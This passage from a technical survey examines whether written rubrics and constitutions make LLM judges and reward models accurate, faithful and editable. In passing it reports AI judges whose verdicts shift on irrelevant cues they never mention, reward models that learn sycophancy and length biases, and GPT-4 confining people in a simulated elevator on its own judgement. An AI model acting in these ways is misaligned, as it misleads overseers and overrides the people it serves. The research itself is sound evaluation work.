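| System | Rules depend on | Accuracy with rules | Comparable judge without rules | Best ordinary reward model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric, 8B judge | Nothing (one fixed list) | 84.6% | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| CDRRM, 8B judge without extra training | The prompt and both answers | 85.8% | 76.4% | 81.4% |
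| Rubric-ARM | The prompt | 74.8% | 64.9% (a different model) | None |

Each row averages a different set of benchmarks, so the rows cannot be ranked against each other.

An 8-billion-parameter judge scored 81.8% without any rubric and 84.6% with the rubric of Xie and colleagues, so most of its ability does not come from the 70 pairs used to derive the rubric. With the five-rule constitution method of Inverse Constitutional AI, it scored 84.5%. Xie and colleagues emphasise that the judge with their rubric beats a Skywork reward model of the same size and family, which was trained on 26 million pairs and scored 82.0%. The best Skywork model scored 90.9%, higher than any judge with any rubric in the study.

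CDRRM does better against the reward models in its own comparison. Its advantage comes mostly from RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can avoid favouring answers just because they are longer and more polished. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the largest version of CDRRM scored 83.4%, while the ordinary reward model with the best overall score got 44.8%. But the comparison leaves out the newer Skywork model, which scored 96.0% on all of RM-Bench in Xie and colleagues' tests, against CDRRM's 87.6%.

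The two papers also report different scores for the same judge without rules. Liu and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B at 74.7% on RM-Bench, while Xie and colleagues, who let it reason before answering, measured 86.9%. That is slightly above the 86.1% that Liu and colleagues obtained with rubrics. Some of the improvement attributed to rubrics may therefore come from any method that makes a judge examine both answers before it decides.

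Nearly two-thirds of Rubric-ARM's average lead over the directly prompted judge comes from five of the ten test sets, which check whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. A rubric writer can often copy the decisive rule for such a prompt straight from the request. In two of the five, the label comes from an automatic check for broken instructions rather than a person's preference. On HelpSteer3, which records human preferences, Rubric-ARM scored 69.8% and the direct judge 70.3%.

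The direct judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also weak. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78.5% without a rubric. Comparing Rubric-ARM with Rubric-RM, an earlier system from *OpenRubrics* (2025), is fairer because both use the same small base model. Rubric-ARM scored higher on all ten sets, averaging 74.8% against 70.1%, so training the writer and the judge together seems to produce better rules, better judging or both.

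The results show that written rules can bring a small general-purpose judge within several points of the best black-box reward models, but not that the rules match those models. The rules help most when a request has definite requirements.

### Missing rules and misapplied rules

An accuracy score does not show why a judge given written rules fails. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) treats a rule's verdict as the true label plus a single noise term that covers vague wording, mistakes by the judge and peculiarities of the case. To separate these causes, an experiment has to change one part of the system and keep the rest fixed.

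*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the same judge with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one written by experts. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers with established human labels, and the experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Judges without rubrics agreed with the human labels on 40% to 47% of pairs. Systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and the experts' rubrics added another 27 points. Since the judge and the labels stayed the same, those 27 points measure what the models' own rubrics lacked. The remaining gap of roughly 15 points must come from noisy labels, errors in applying the rules, or gaps in the experts' rubrics.

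The missing rules are often ones the user didn't state. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. Giving the models more computing time to write rubrics did little to close the gap.

RubricBench favours hard cases, including many where the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so judges do worse on it than they would on ordinary pairs. This is partly why ordinary reward models score close to chance on it. But it also provides the best evidence that judgement is not too complex for a short list of rules. Most of the experts' rubrics have only four to six yes-or-no checks, and these were enough to decide most of the cases, as long as they were the right checks for the prompt.

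The same written rules can produce very different results with different judges. Xie and colleagues gave the same rubric of five themes to two judges of equal size. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.4%. Since the rubric was the same, the 35-point difference comes from the judges. The difference is nearly as large without the rubric, which raised Llama's score by less than two points. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which learns rubrics for writing sections of research papers, likewise concludes that the quality of the judge matters as much as the quality of the rubric.

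### Coverage against readability

If short lists leave something out, adding rules could help, but how much depends on whether the rules make the same mistakes. Suppose that each rule picks the right answer 65% of the time, which is about how accurate Auto-Rubric's individual themes are on the pairs where they favour one answer. If the rules' mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote among five rules would be right 76% of the time, and a vote among 25 would be right 94% of the time. If the rules all made the same mistakes, a vote among 25 would still be right only 65% of the time.

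Real rules overlap a great deal. Liu and colleagues found that most rubrics in an existing dataset had at least seven rules. When they deleted a few at random and retrained the judge, accuracy changed by less than half a point. In WIMHF, adding features did not improve predictions either. But in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which merges many specific rules into one rubric for judging images, accuracy kept rising as the rubric gained criteria. Its rubrics raised the accuracy of several AI judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points.

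Making rules more specific gives a different kind of improvement, and it is harder to combine with readability. Broad rules apply to almost every prompt but often don't settle which response is better. One of Auto-Rubric's themes asks for conciseness and another for comprehensive detail, so when a short answer competes with a thorough one, the list supports either choice and a reader cannot tell which the judge will prefer. A rule about thumb wars avoids this ambiguity but is useless for the next prompt. The format of the rules involves a similar compromise. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques can express more but are hard to turn into a score.

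Specific rules do not always perform better than general ones. *ARES* (2026) trained models with rewards from either question-specific rubrics or one general list. The specific rubrics gave better results on average, but the general list did better on HealthBench and WritingBench, which test medical conversations and writing. A list short enough to read in a minute may perform as well as specific rubrics when a few broad qualities account for most of what makes an answer good.

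Specific rules make each rubric look clear, so it is easy to underestimate how long a whole collection takes to read. OpenRubrics has about 35,600 examples, most with seven or more rules, which makes roughly 250,000 rules in all. Reading them at ten seconds each would take almost 700 hours. A person can check the rubric behind one disputed verdict, which a reward model doesn't allow, but reading the whole collection to find out what it rewards is impractical.

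When a model writes a separate rubric for each prompt, a developer cannot change a general preference by editing one rule. Suppose a developer finds that many of the rubrics penalise answers for admitting uncertainty. Deleting that rule from one rubric changes the verdicts on only one prompt. The general preference is stored in the weights of the model that writes the rubrics, where it is as hard to see as it would be in a reward model. To change it, the developer has to retrain that model or give it new instructions, then read a sample of new rubrics to check whether the preference has gone.

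## Are the recovered rules the real reasons for the judgements?

Editing a rule will have the expected effect only if the rule is faithful, meaning that it names something the decision depended on. A rule can reproduce nearly all of a judge's verdicts (high fidelity) without being faithful, if it names something that tends to accompany the real reason.

### Longer or more detailed?

Suppose an annotator compares 100 pairs of answers, and in every pair the longer answer is also the more detailed one. The annotator chooses that answer 80 times. "Prefer longer answers" and "prefer more detailed answers" both agree with 80% of the labels. No analysis of these pairs can distinguish between the two rules, because both rules lead to the same choice every time.

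Suppose the annotator really cares about detail and ignores length. A new model starts padding its answers, so that in 40 of the next 100 pairs the longer answer has less detail. The annotator still chooses the more detailed answer 80% of the time. The rule about length matches 80% of the labels on the 60 ordinary pairs but only 20% on the 40 padded ones. In total, it matches 48 + 8 = 56 of the 100 labels.

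| Pairs | "Prefer longer answers" | "Prefer more detailed answers" |
|---|---|---|
| The original 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 unseen pairs of the same kind | about 80% | about 80% |
| 100 new pairs, 40 of them with padding | 56% | 80% |
| The original 100, after an editor cuts the detailed answers until they are the shorter ones but keeps every fact | 20% | 80% |

If the annotator had cared about length instead, the two columns would swap in the last two rows and the first two rows would stay the same.

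The difference matters when someone edits the rule. A developer who thinks a trained model's answers are too long might change "prefer longer answers" to "prefer shorter answers". The new rule would reward the less detailed answer in every original pair, so the model could learn to leave out the facts the annotator wanted.

### Verdicts that don't come from the rules

Another problem is that an AI judge may reach the right verdict whatever rules it is given, because it already favours some responses over others. On the original AlpacaEval labels, for example, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often without a constitution than with one.

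Sometimes the rules alone cannot determine the verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and uses at most 12 words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four qualities but no weights. If the first two criteria count for 0.35 each and the others for 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, but if the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. A judge that picks a winner has therefore added its own weighting, even if people agree with its choice.

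To see how often this happens, Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact results of comparing two answers on five criteria. They told the models not to name a winner if each answer was better on at least one criterion, and specifically banned counting criteria. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer after the two were swapped, and it was always the answer that met more criteria, so these choices followed the banned rule.

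In this test, models that reason before answering broke the instructions in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot recover a weighting that nobody has specified. When GPT-6.1-sol judged full answers under a rubric without weights, it picked a winner without stating the weighting it had assumed in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

### Three controls

Removing the rules is the simplest way to find out how much they contribute. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of two inexpensive models grade answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. They graded the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. Lin measured reliability as the share of score variation that came from differences between answers rather than between judges.

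Reliability, meaning how well the judges agreed with one another, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so the written criteria made no measurable difference. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628. The criteria don't explain the scores, since the judges gave almost the same scores without them. The experiment did not test whether human examiners would have agreed with the judges, and with only 12 questions it could have missed a small effect.

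A second control gives the judge irrelevant rules, to test whether the extracted rules help because of their content or because any list makes a judge read more carefully. Henneking and Beger used rules about cats and dogs, which did much worse than the extracted rules on UltraFeedback but nearly as well on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

The most demanding control is to reverse the rules. A judge that follows its rules should then reverse its verdicts, as GPT-4o partly did when it received constitutions for flipped labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with criteria that doctors had written for 1,000 medical conversations. A language model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, while the conversation and the answer stayed the same. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from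 another.

Some of these failures may not be mistakes by the judge. If a criterion requires a low dose and its reversal requires a high one, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and old, and it performed poorly on the task in general. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to break it, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Preferences that override the criterion and a limited ability to apply criteria would both produce these results.

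Stronger judges make this kind of mistake too, although isolated cases do not show how often they do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required output in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because the user had written in English.

These controls test whether a judge uses its rules, but they cannot show that the rules are the annotator's reasons. A judge could follow "prefer longer answers" perfectly even if the annotator had a different reason for preferring those answers.

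### Weaker tests of a rule

Agreement on unseen pairs is the weakest evidence that a rule is faithful. It shows that the rule didn't succeed by luck on one sample, but features that occur together in the old pairs usually occur together in the new ones too. The test is more useful when the new pairs come from a different source, like the padded answers in the example.

Comparing the rules with the reasons people give provides somewhat better evidence. Some annotators for Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF, which finds features statistically, never uses these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues had a language model check whether the explanation matched any of the roughly four features active in the pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when they substituted four random inactive features.

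The 27-point gap shows that the features describe differences that annotators notice and mention, but it is weaker evidence that these differences decided the choice. The two answers hardly differ on an inactive feature, so almost any remark about a real difference would favour the active ones. A harder control would use features that are active in the pair but don't predict the labels. Movva and colleagues warn that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

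People's explanations are also an imperfect standard. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, people choosing between four identical pairs of stockings preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by supposed differences between the stockings, and nobody gave position as a reason.

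*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) similarly found that people comparing AI answers can justify choices they did not make. Fifty participants chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a new page. In a fifth of the trials, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many justified the answer they had rejected. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, but after the swap praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

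Participants saw only one unfamiliar text on the second page, which made the swaps hard to notice. Some of their explanations still fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Even so, an explanation written after a choice can describe the text on the screen instead of the reason for the choice.

Other research suggests that people have more insight into their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants estimated how much weight they had given to each attribute of the options. Their estimates correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices, at an average of 0.57 to 0.86 depending on the study. Philosophers also dispute the usual interpretation of the stockings experiment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it have not identified the proper targets of introspection. People probably report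 their reasons best when the options have a few clearly defined attributes. Two long answers from a language model rarely do, so a match between a rule and an annotator's explanation is evidence for the rule but does not settle whether it was the annotator's real reason.

In a stronger test, a person reads the rules and predicts the judge's verdict on a new pair. This compares the rules with what the judge does, whereas an explanation records only what someone believes about the judge. It also tests the wording of the rules rather than the numbers behind them. Because readers could predict some verdicts from their own preferences, the test needs a control group that makes predictions without the rules. In this kind of comparison, GloVE's rules did not significantly improve people's predictions.

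A reader can also predict well from a rule that is not faithful. Anyone who learned that longer answers tend to win would have predicted 80 of the original 100 choices. He and colleagues found the same weakness in automated predictions about a reward model called FsfairX. Explanations written by GPT-4o predicted FsfairX's preferred answer in 74.6% of cases, and those from an older method with a fixed list of attributes in 74.5%, so the two methods were about equally good at prediction. But 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed the researchers' test of adding and removing each behaviour, compared with 21% for the older method.

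### Changing one property at a time

The strongest test changes a single property of an answer and checks whether the score or verdict changes. This is hard because whoever edits the answer tends to change other properties too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a partial solution, which they demonstrated with an artificial problem. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much an initial vowel affected FsfairX's scores. The true effect should be close to zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which nobody had asked for, and the score rose to −5.6. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the vowel cost two points:

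$$R(\text{original}) - R(\text{rewrite}) = -7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$$

The solution is to rewrite the review a second time, so that it begins with a vowel again, and to compare the two rewrites. Neither of them has typos, so the effect disappears:

$$R(\text{rewrite of the rewrite}) - R(\text{rewrite}) = -5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$$

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. Rewriting twice gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than comparing the average scores of answers with and without each property. They conclude that reward models' well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. Their results also suggest that a reward model built to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias, had reduced the length bias less than it seemed.

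Rewriting twice cancels only the changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as correcting typos. If the rewriter adds facts whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, the estimated effect of length will still include the effect of detail. Telling the rewriter to add words without adding information would separate the two better, but someone would have to check that it had done so.

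The same approach can test whether an AI judge's explanations are faithful. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested AI judges with cues that should not affect a verdict, such as a text's source or its author's age, gender or education. The cues changed the judges' verdicts, sometimes sharply, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their justifications. Asking an AI judge why it chose an answer is therefore a poor way to find its rules.

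Controlled changes can also miss a real reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations for denied requests, discusses cases where several reasons are each enough for a denial, so removing one doesn't change the decision. The losing answer about Jane's apples leaves Jane out and also turns 4.5 into 4, so a judge might still reject it after an editor corrected one of the mistakes. This is less of a problem for reward models than for judges that give only a verdict, because a reward model's score can rise even when the improvement is too small to change the winner.

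### A reward model with labelled parts

Some reward models have named criteria built in. ArmoRM gives each answer 19 scores, with labels such as "helpfulness", "correctness" and "verbosity", and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. An independent audit in 2026 examined whether the labels describe what the scores measure.

On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only one of the 19 scores met the audit's threshold of favouring the human-chosen answer in at least 65% of pairs. The verbosity score favoured it in 39%. This is weak evidence about whether the scores measure what their labels claim, because a perfect measure of wordiness would do equally badly if the annotators preferred concise answers.

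A later, more relevant test in the audit used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had rated each answer separately on five qualities. The test selected pairs of answers that differed by at least two points on one quality and by no more than one point on any other. The verbosity score was higher for the wordier answer in 95% of 200 such pairs, and the complexity score was higher for the more complex answer in 86% of 35, so these two labels seem accurate. The scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were higher for the better answer in only 65% to 67% of their pairs, so those labels are much less accurate.

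The scores for helpfulness and correctness were also almost perfectly correlated (rank correlation 0.94), so the model hardly distinguishes between the two despite their different names. However, selecting suitable pairs of answers is a weaker test than editing answers, because the two answers in a pair could still differ in ways that nobody had rated.

### Why correlates still matter

A rule that misstates the annotators' reasons can still help predict what a reward model will learn from their labels. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause people's choices. The model learns only from the answers and labels, so given the 100 pairs about length and detail, it could learn to reward either or both.

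Reward models do seem to learn such correlates. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models, found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and attributed some of them to spurious correlations. Given the length bias, Reber and colleagues' more reassuring result may not hold for every model.

Training doesn't strengthen every correlate, though. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an open-source reward model, one from before training on HH-RLHF and one from after. With other features held constant, the earlier version scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, while the later one scored it 2.09 points higher. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone still often made the later version's scores agree less with the human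 choices.

A reward model can also acquire a preference that is not in the labels. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. When half the pairs were swapped, the labels contained no information about which answer people preferred, yet the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Rules that describe the labels would not have predicted this, so developers need to test the finished reward model as well as the data.

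A feature that only correlates with people's judgements can still help developers find labels that would train a reward model to favour bad answers. Movva and colleagues used the feature for refusals to find 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had typically preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed the labels. They did not need to know why people had disliked the refusals. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%. Guessing would score 25%.

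A model trained on annotators' judgements can therefore learn to apply a rule that the annotators didn't use. For example, a reward model trained on Community Alignment could learn the rule against mentioning sustainability.

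## Does an AI judge read an edited rule as its writer meant it?

Suppose a developer finds the rule "prefer answers that do not mention sustainability" in a constitution and adds the exception "but if the user asks about the environment, prefer the answer that covers it". The developer then gives the new wording to the same AI judge without retraining it. For the edit to work, the judge has to respond to the change, interpret the words as the developer meant them, apply them to the right cases and leave its other verdicts unchanged.

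### Measuring an edit

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, only one answer in each pair mentions sustainability, and the user asked about the environment in 20 of the pairs. Under the old rule, the judge always picked the answer that didn't mention sustainability, so the edit should reverse its verdict on those 20 pairs and leave the other 80 unchanged. If the judge reverses 15 of the 20 but also 8 of the 80, it agrees with the developer on 15 + 72 = 87 pairs, only 7 more than a judge that ignored the edit.

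Two separate rates are more informative. The judge made 75% of the intended changes and changed 10% of the verdicts it should have left alone. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares versions of a rubric with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the outputs whose verdict changed. Here 15 verdicts changed for the better and 8 for the worse. Random changes would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so 100 pairs are too few to show that the edit helped.

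Some verdicts also change when the rule stays the same, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. To measure this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) sent a tenth of its requests to the judges again. If rerunning the same requests changes 5% of verdicts, the edit accounts for only about half of the 10% in the example.

Neither rate shows why the judge missed five of the intended changes. It may have ignored the exception, or read it more narrowly than the developer did and not counted a question about cutting heating bills. It may also have overlooked a relevant paragraph in a long answer. The developer can test whether the judge notices a rule at all by completely reversing it. To test how the judge interprets the exception, the developer can label which prompts it covers and compare those labels with the judge's. Rules with undisputed answers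 test whether the judge can apply what it has understood.

### Judges trained to follow any rule

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge to score answers under whatever rule it is given. The judge reads the rule, the prompt and a list of answers, reasons in writing, then scores and ranks the answers. The researchers wrote 200 rules about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark, RABench.

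For RABench, ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow one of the rules. Four strong models scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm kept the orderings that most of them agreed on. Two people then checked each ranking, and the team discarded any that either rejected. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

At NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their rules from people's written comments on AI answers. A language model turned each comment into short rules with a yes or no, such as "includes inline comments: no". The researchers kept a rule only if all the annotators of an answer had made a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million candidates to about 33,000 examples with 1,414 distinct rules. They then trained a judge to say whether a single answer $x$ to a prompt $p$ meets a rule $r$. The reward is the judge's confidence in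 "yes" relative to "no":

$$R(p, x, r) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid p, x, r) - \log P(\text{No} \mid p, x, r)$$

The benchmark PrincipleBench has 487 pairs of answers. In each pair, all three human annotators agreed that one answer meets a rule and the other does not. The rules cover seven qualities, including clarity, accuracy, relevance and lack of repetition.

| Judge | Reads the rule? | RABench | PrincipleBench |
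|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 82.5% | – |
| RewardAnything | Yes | 81.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, from which RewardAnything was trained | Yes | 71.3% | – |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without rules | No | 67.4% | – |
| NVIDIA's judge, immediate verdict | Yes | – | 91.6% |
| NVIDIA's judge, written reasoning first | Yes | – | 83.8% |
| NVIDIA's ordinary reward model | No | – | 89.5% |

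The scores overstate how well the judges follow rules. A judge that isn't given the rule still scores 67.4% on RABench, probably because the models that follow a rule best also tend to write the best answers. Reading the rule therefore adds about 14 points to RewardAnything's score. GPT-4.1's score is not fully independent of the reference rankings, since it was one of the four models that produced them.

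On PrincipleBench, a judge that reads the rule scores only two points higher, or about ten pairs, than one that doesn't. The rules describe qualities that most people want anyway, so the answer that meets the rule is usually the better answer overall. A benchmark for edited rules needs cases where the answer that meets the rule is the weaker one overall.

The comparisons still suggest that reinforcement learning and reasoning help a judge follow rules. Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything with reinforcement learning. When they instead trained the same model to imitate the reference judgments, it scored 62.3% on RABench, worse than before any training. Without reasoning, RewardAnything's score fell to 73.9%.

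On PrincipleBench, by contrast, NVIDIA's reasoning judge did worse than the one that answered immediately. The gap was large for relevance (79.7% against 94.9%) and repetition (82.1% against 100%). Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about mathematics and code pay too much attention to correctness, even when the rule is about something else. The two judges also started from different base models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

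The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments, RewardAnything scored 77.1% when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. Rewording a rule will not fix verdicts that depend on position. NVIDIA's judges avoid the problem by scoring each answer separately.

### Clear rules, wrong verdicts

Bagaria and colleagues found that a small judge kept most of its verdicts when they reversed the criterion. A classifier that saw the criterion but not the answer could also predict the judge's verdict better than chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, which could explain much of the classifier's accuracy.

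Current models do far better with explicit rules. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested 18 models on 2,458 cases, each with one rule and one long output. The researchers had removed ambiguous rules, so the test mainly measures how well models apply clear ones. The top scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on transcripts of coding work, with satisfied and broken rules weighted equally. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels.

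In most of the remaining errors, judges either accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements that the rule did not contain. In one case, the rule was that an assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to share a password-like key but named the hidden instruction as its reason. The judge passed the response, apparently because the refusal itself was right.

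Good judges also make different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required in coding transcripts, but was lenient about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did roughly the reverse. A developer who has worded a rule to suit one judge therefore needs to test it again after switching to another. *RubricEval* (2026), which covers ordinary instructions, found that judges had particular trouble with rules about format and staying in character. Code can check many format rules more reliably than a language model.

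Editing one rule can also change the verdicts on other rules. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one rule changes with the other rules it checks at the same time, even when the answer is the same. In the 18-model study, checking four or five rules at once lowered the scores of all six models tested this way on coding transcripts, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. Checking each rule separately prevents this interference, but it takes more calls to the judge and doesn't suit a constitution whose rules the judge has to weigh against each other.

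### Words with unexpected meanings

A judge can apply a rule consistently and still give one of its words a meaning the writer did not intend. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) looked for such words by comparing how they change a model's writing with how people expect them to change it.

Their method first has the model write a text with a word such as "enthusiastic" in the prompt. It then takes the same prompt without the word and calculates which small change to the model's internal representation of it would make the enthusiastic text more likely:

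$$v_w = \nabla_{h}\,\log p(o_w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the plain prompt, $h$ is the list of numbers that represents part of it inside the model, and $o_w$ is the text written with the word $w$. The average of $v_w$ over 100 prompts describes the word's working meaning. If two words have almost the same average, the model treats them as near-synonyms.

Three people then judge whether asking for one word in each pair should produce more of the other. A mismatch is a pair that the model treats as similar although none of the three people expects the effect. The researchers also built a second version that replaced the people with a language model. They tested each mismatch on 100 prompts, using GPT-4 to compare the texts written with and without the word.

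| Model | Instruction | Unexpected effect | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Write an "enthusiastic" text | More dishonest | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | Write a "humorous" text | More inaccurate | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Edit an answer to be "humorous" | More demeaning | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Edit an answer to be "witty" | More harassing | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | Edit an answer to promote the "value of freedom" | More manipulative | 85% |

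The phrase "value of freedom" comes from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, so this kind of mismatch could affect real training rules.

The rates measure how often the effect appears, not how large it is. One mild tease is enough to make a text with jokes more demeaning than a text without them. In Llama 3's editing tests, the word pairs chosen by the method produced the effect 86% of the time, but pairs chosen without looking at the model, only because people would not expect the effect, still produced it 43% of the time. The method does find real differences between words, but a small difference is enough to count as an "unexpected effect".

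The experiments also tested how two small, old models write, not how they judge. If a judge uses the word "enthusiastic" in the same way as those models, it may reward a dishonest article for being enthusiastic and still appear to have followed the rule. A developer can check for this by adding the word to a rule and measuring what else the texts that newly win have in common. Jones and colleagues suggest replacing a word that has bad side effects, such as "enthusiastic" with "energetic".

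### Rules with several reasonable readings

Sometimes no single reading of a rule is clearly right. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator under Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in. It later released them on the grounds that confinement was now doing more harm than good.

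The researchers measured such ambiguity in 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. Five open models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rule "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

To measure the size of the disagreement, they used entropy:

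$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$. If all five agree, the entropy is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

Lawyers have methods for narrowing the possible readings of a statute, and He and colleagues adapted two of them. The first is to tell the judge how to interpret the rule. They wrote 12 such instructions, including one to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and one to read it broadly, by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, judges usually disagreed most when they had no instruction. But the best instruction differed from rule to rule, and for some rules only a few of the instructions reduced disagreement.

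Judges can also respond to the same instruction in opposite ways. In the 18-model study, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

The second method rewrites the rule, as a government agency might clarify a vague law. One model judged replies under all 12 interpretations, while a smaller model proposed new wordings and kept those that caused the least disagreement.

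| Original rule: a reply must... | Entropy | Rewritten rule: a reply must... | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | 0.345 | not infringe them | 0.096 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce such risks | 0.016 |

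These are large improvements in consistency, but the first two rewrites also make the rule easier to satisfy, and a rule that every reply satisfies would have zero entropy. A pasta recipe arguably breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly meets the new one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but a developer who wanted the model to speak out against torture would have lost that requirement. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the rule still expresses its writer's intent.

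Agreement between judges can also conceal an ambiguity. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a Thai bar exam in which the grading regulation did not cover a point and three examiners disagreed. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. A writer who intends an unusual reading therefore has to spell it out, even if the judges' agreement makes the rule seem clear.

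### Priorities, definitions and examples

The best evidence that an AI judge reads an edited rule as intended is for rules that state explicit priorities. Yu and colleagues gave RewardAnything different rules for the same answers, using the part of RM-Bench that pairs a correct, concise answer with a wrong but detailed one. The judge scored 82.5% when the rule was to consider only correctness, and 81.6% when length could break ties between equally correct answers. Its score was notably lower when the rule gave length and accuracy equal importance. Changing a few words was therefore enough to alter many verdicts in the intended direction.

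Listing goals without ranking them can be worse than saying almost nothing. "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" led to worse results than "Good responses are preferred". The wrong answers in this test are the detailed ones, so a judge that follows the first rule has to give them credit for detail. The best of the three versions put correctness first and stated that a concise correct answer beats a detailed wrong one. However, that statement describes exactly the cases in the test, and a developer can rarely anticipate conflicts so precisely.

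Priorities also help only if the judge assesses each criterion as the writer would. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the reasoning judges were reliable when they received the result for each criterion, but did much worse when they had to assess the answers themselves. On pairs where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, the rule required the judge not to name a winner. GPT-6.1-sol still named one in 16 of 45 cases, and an open-weight judge did so in 25 of 29.

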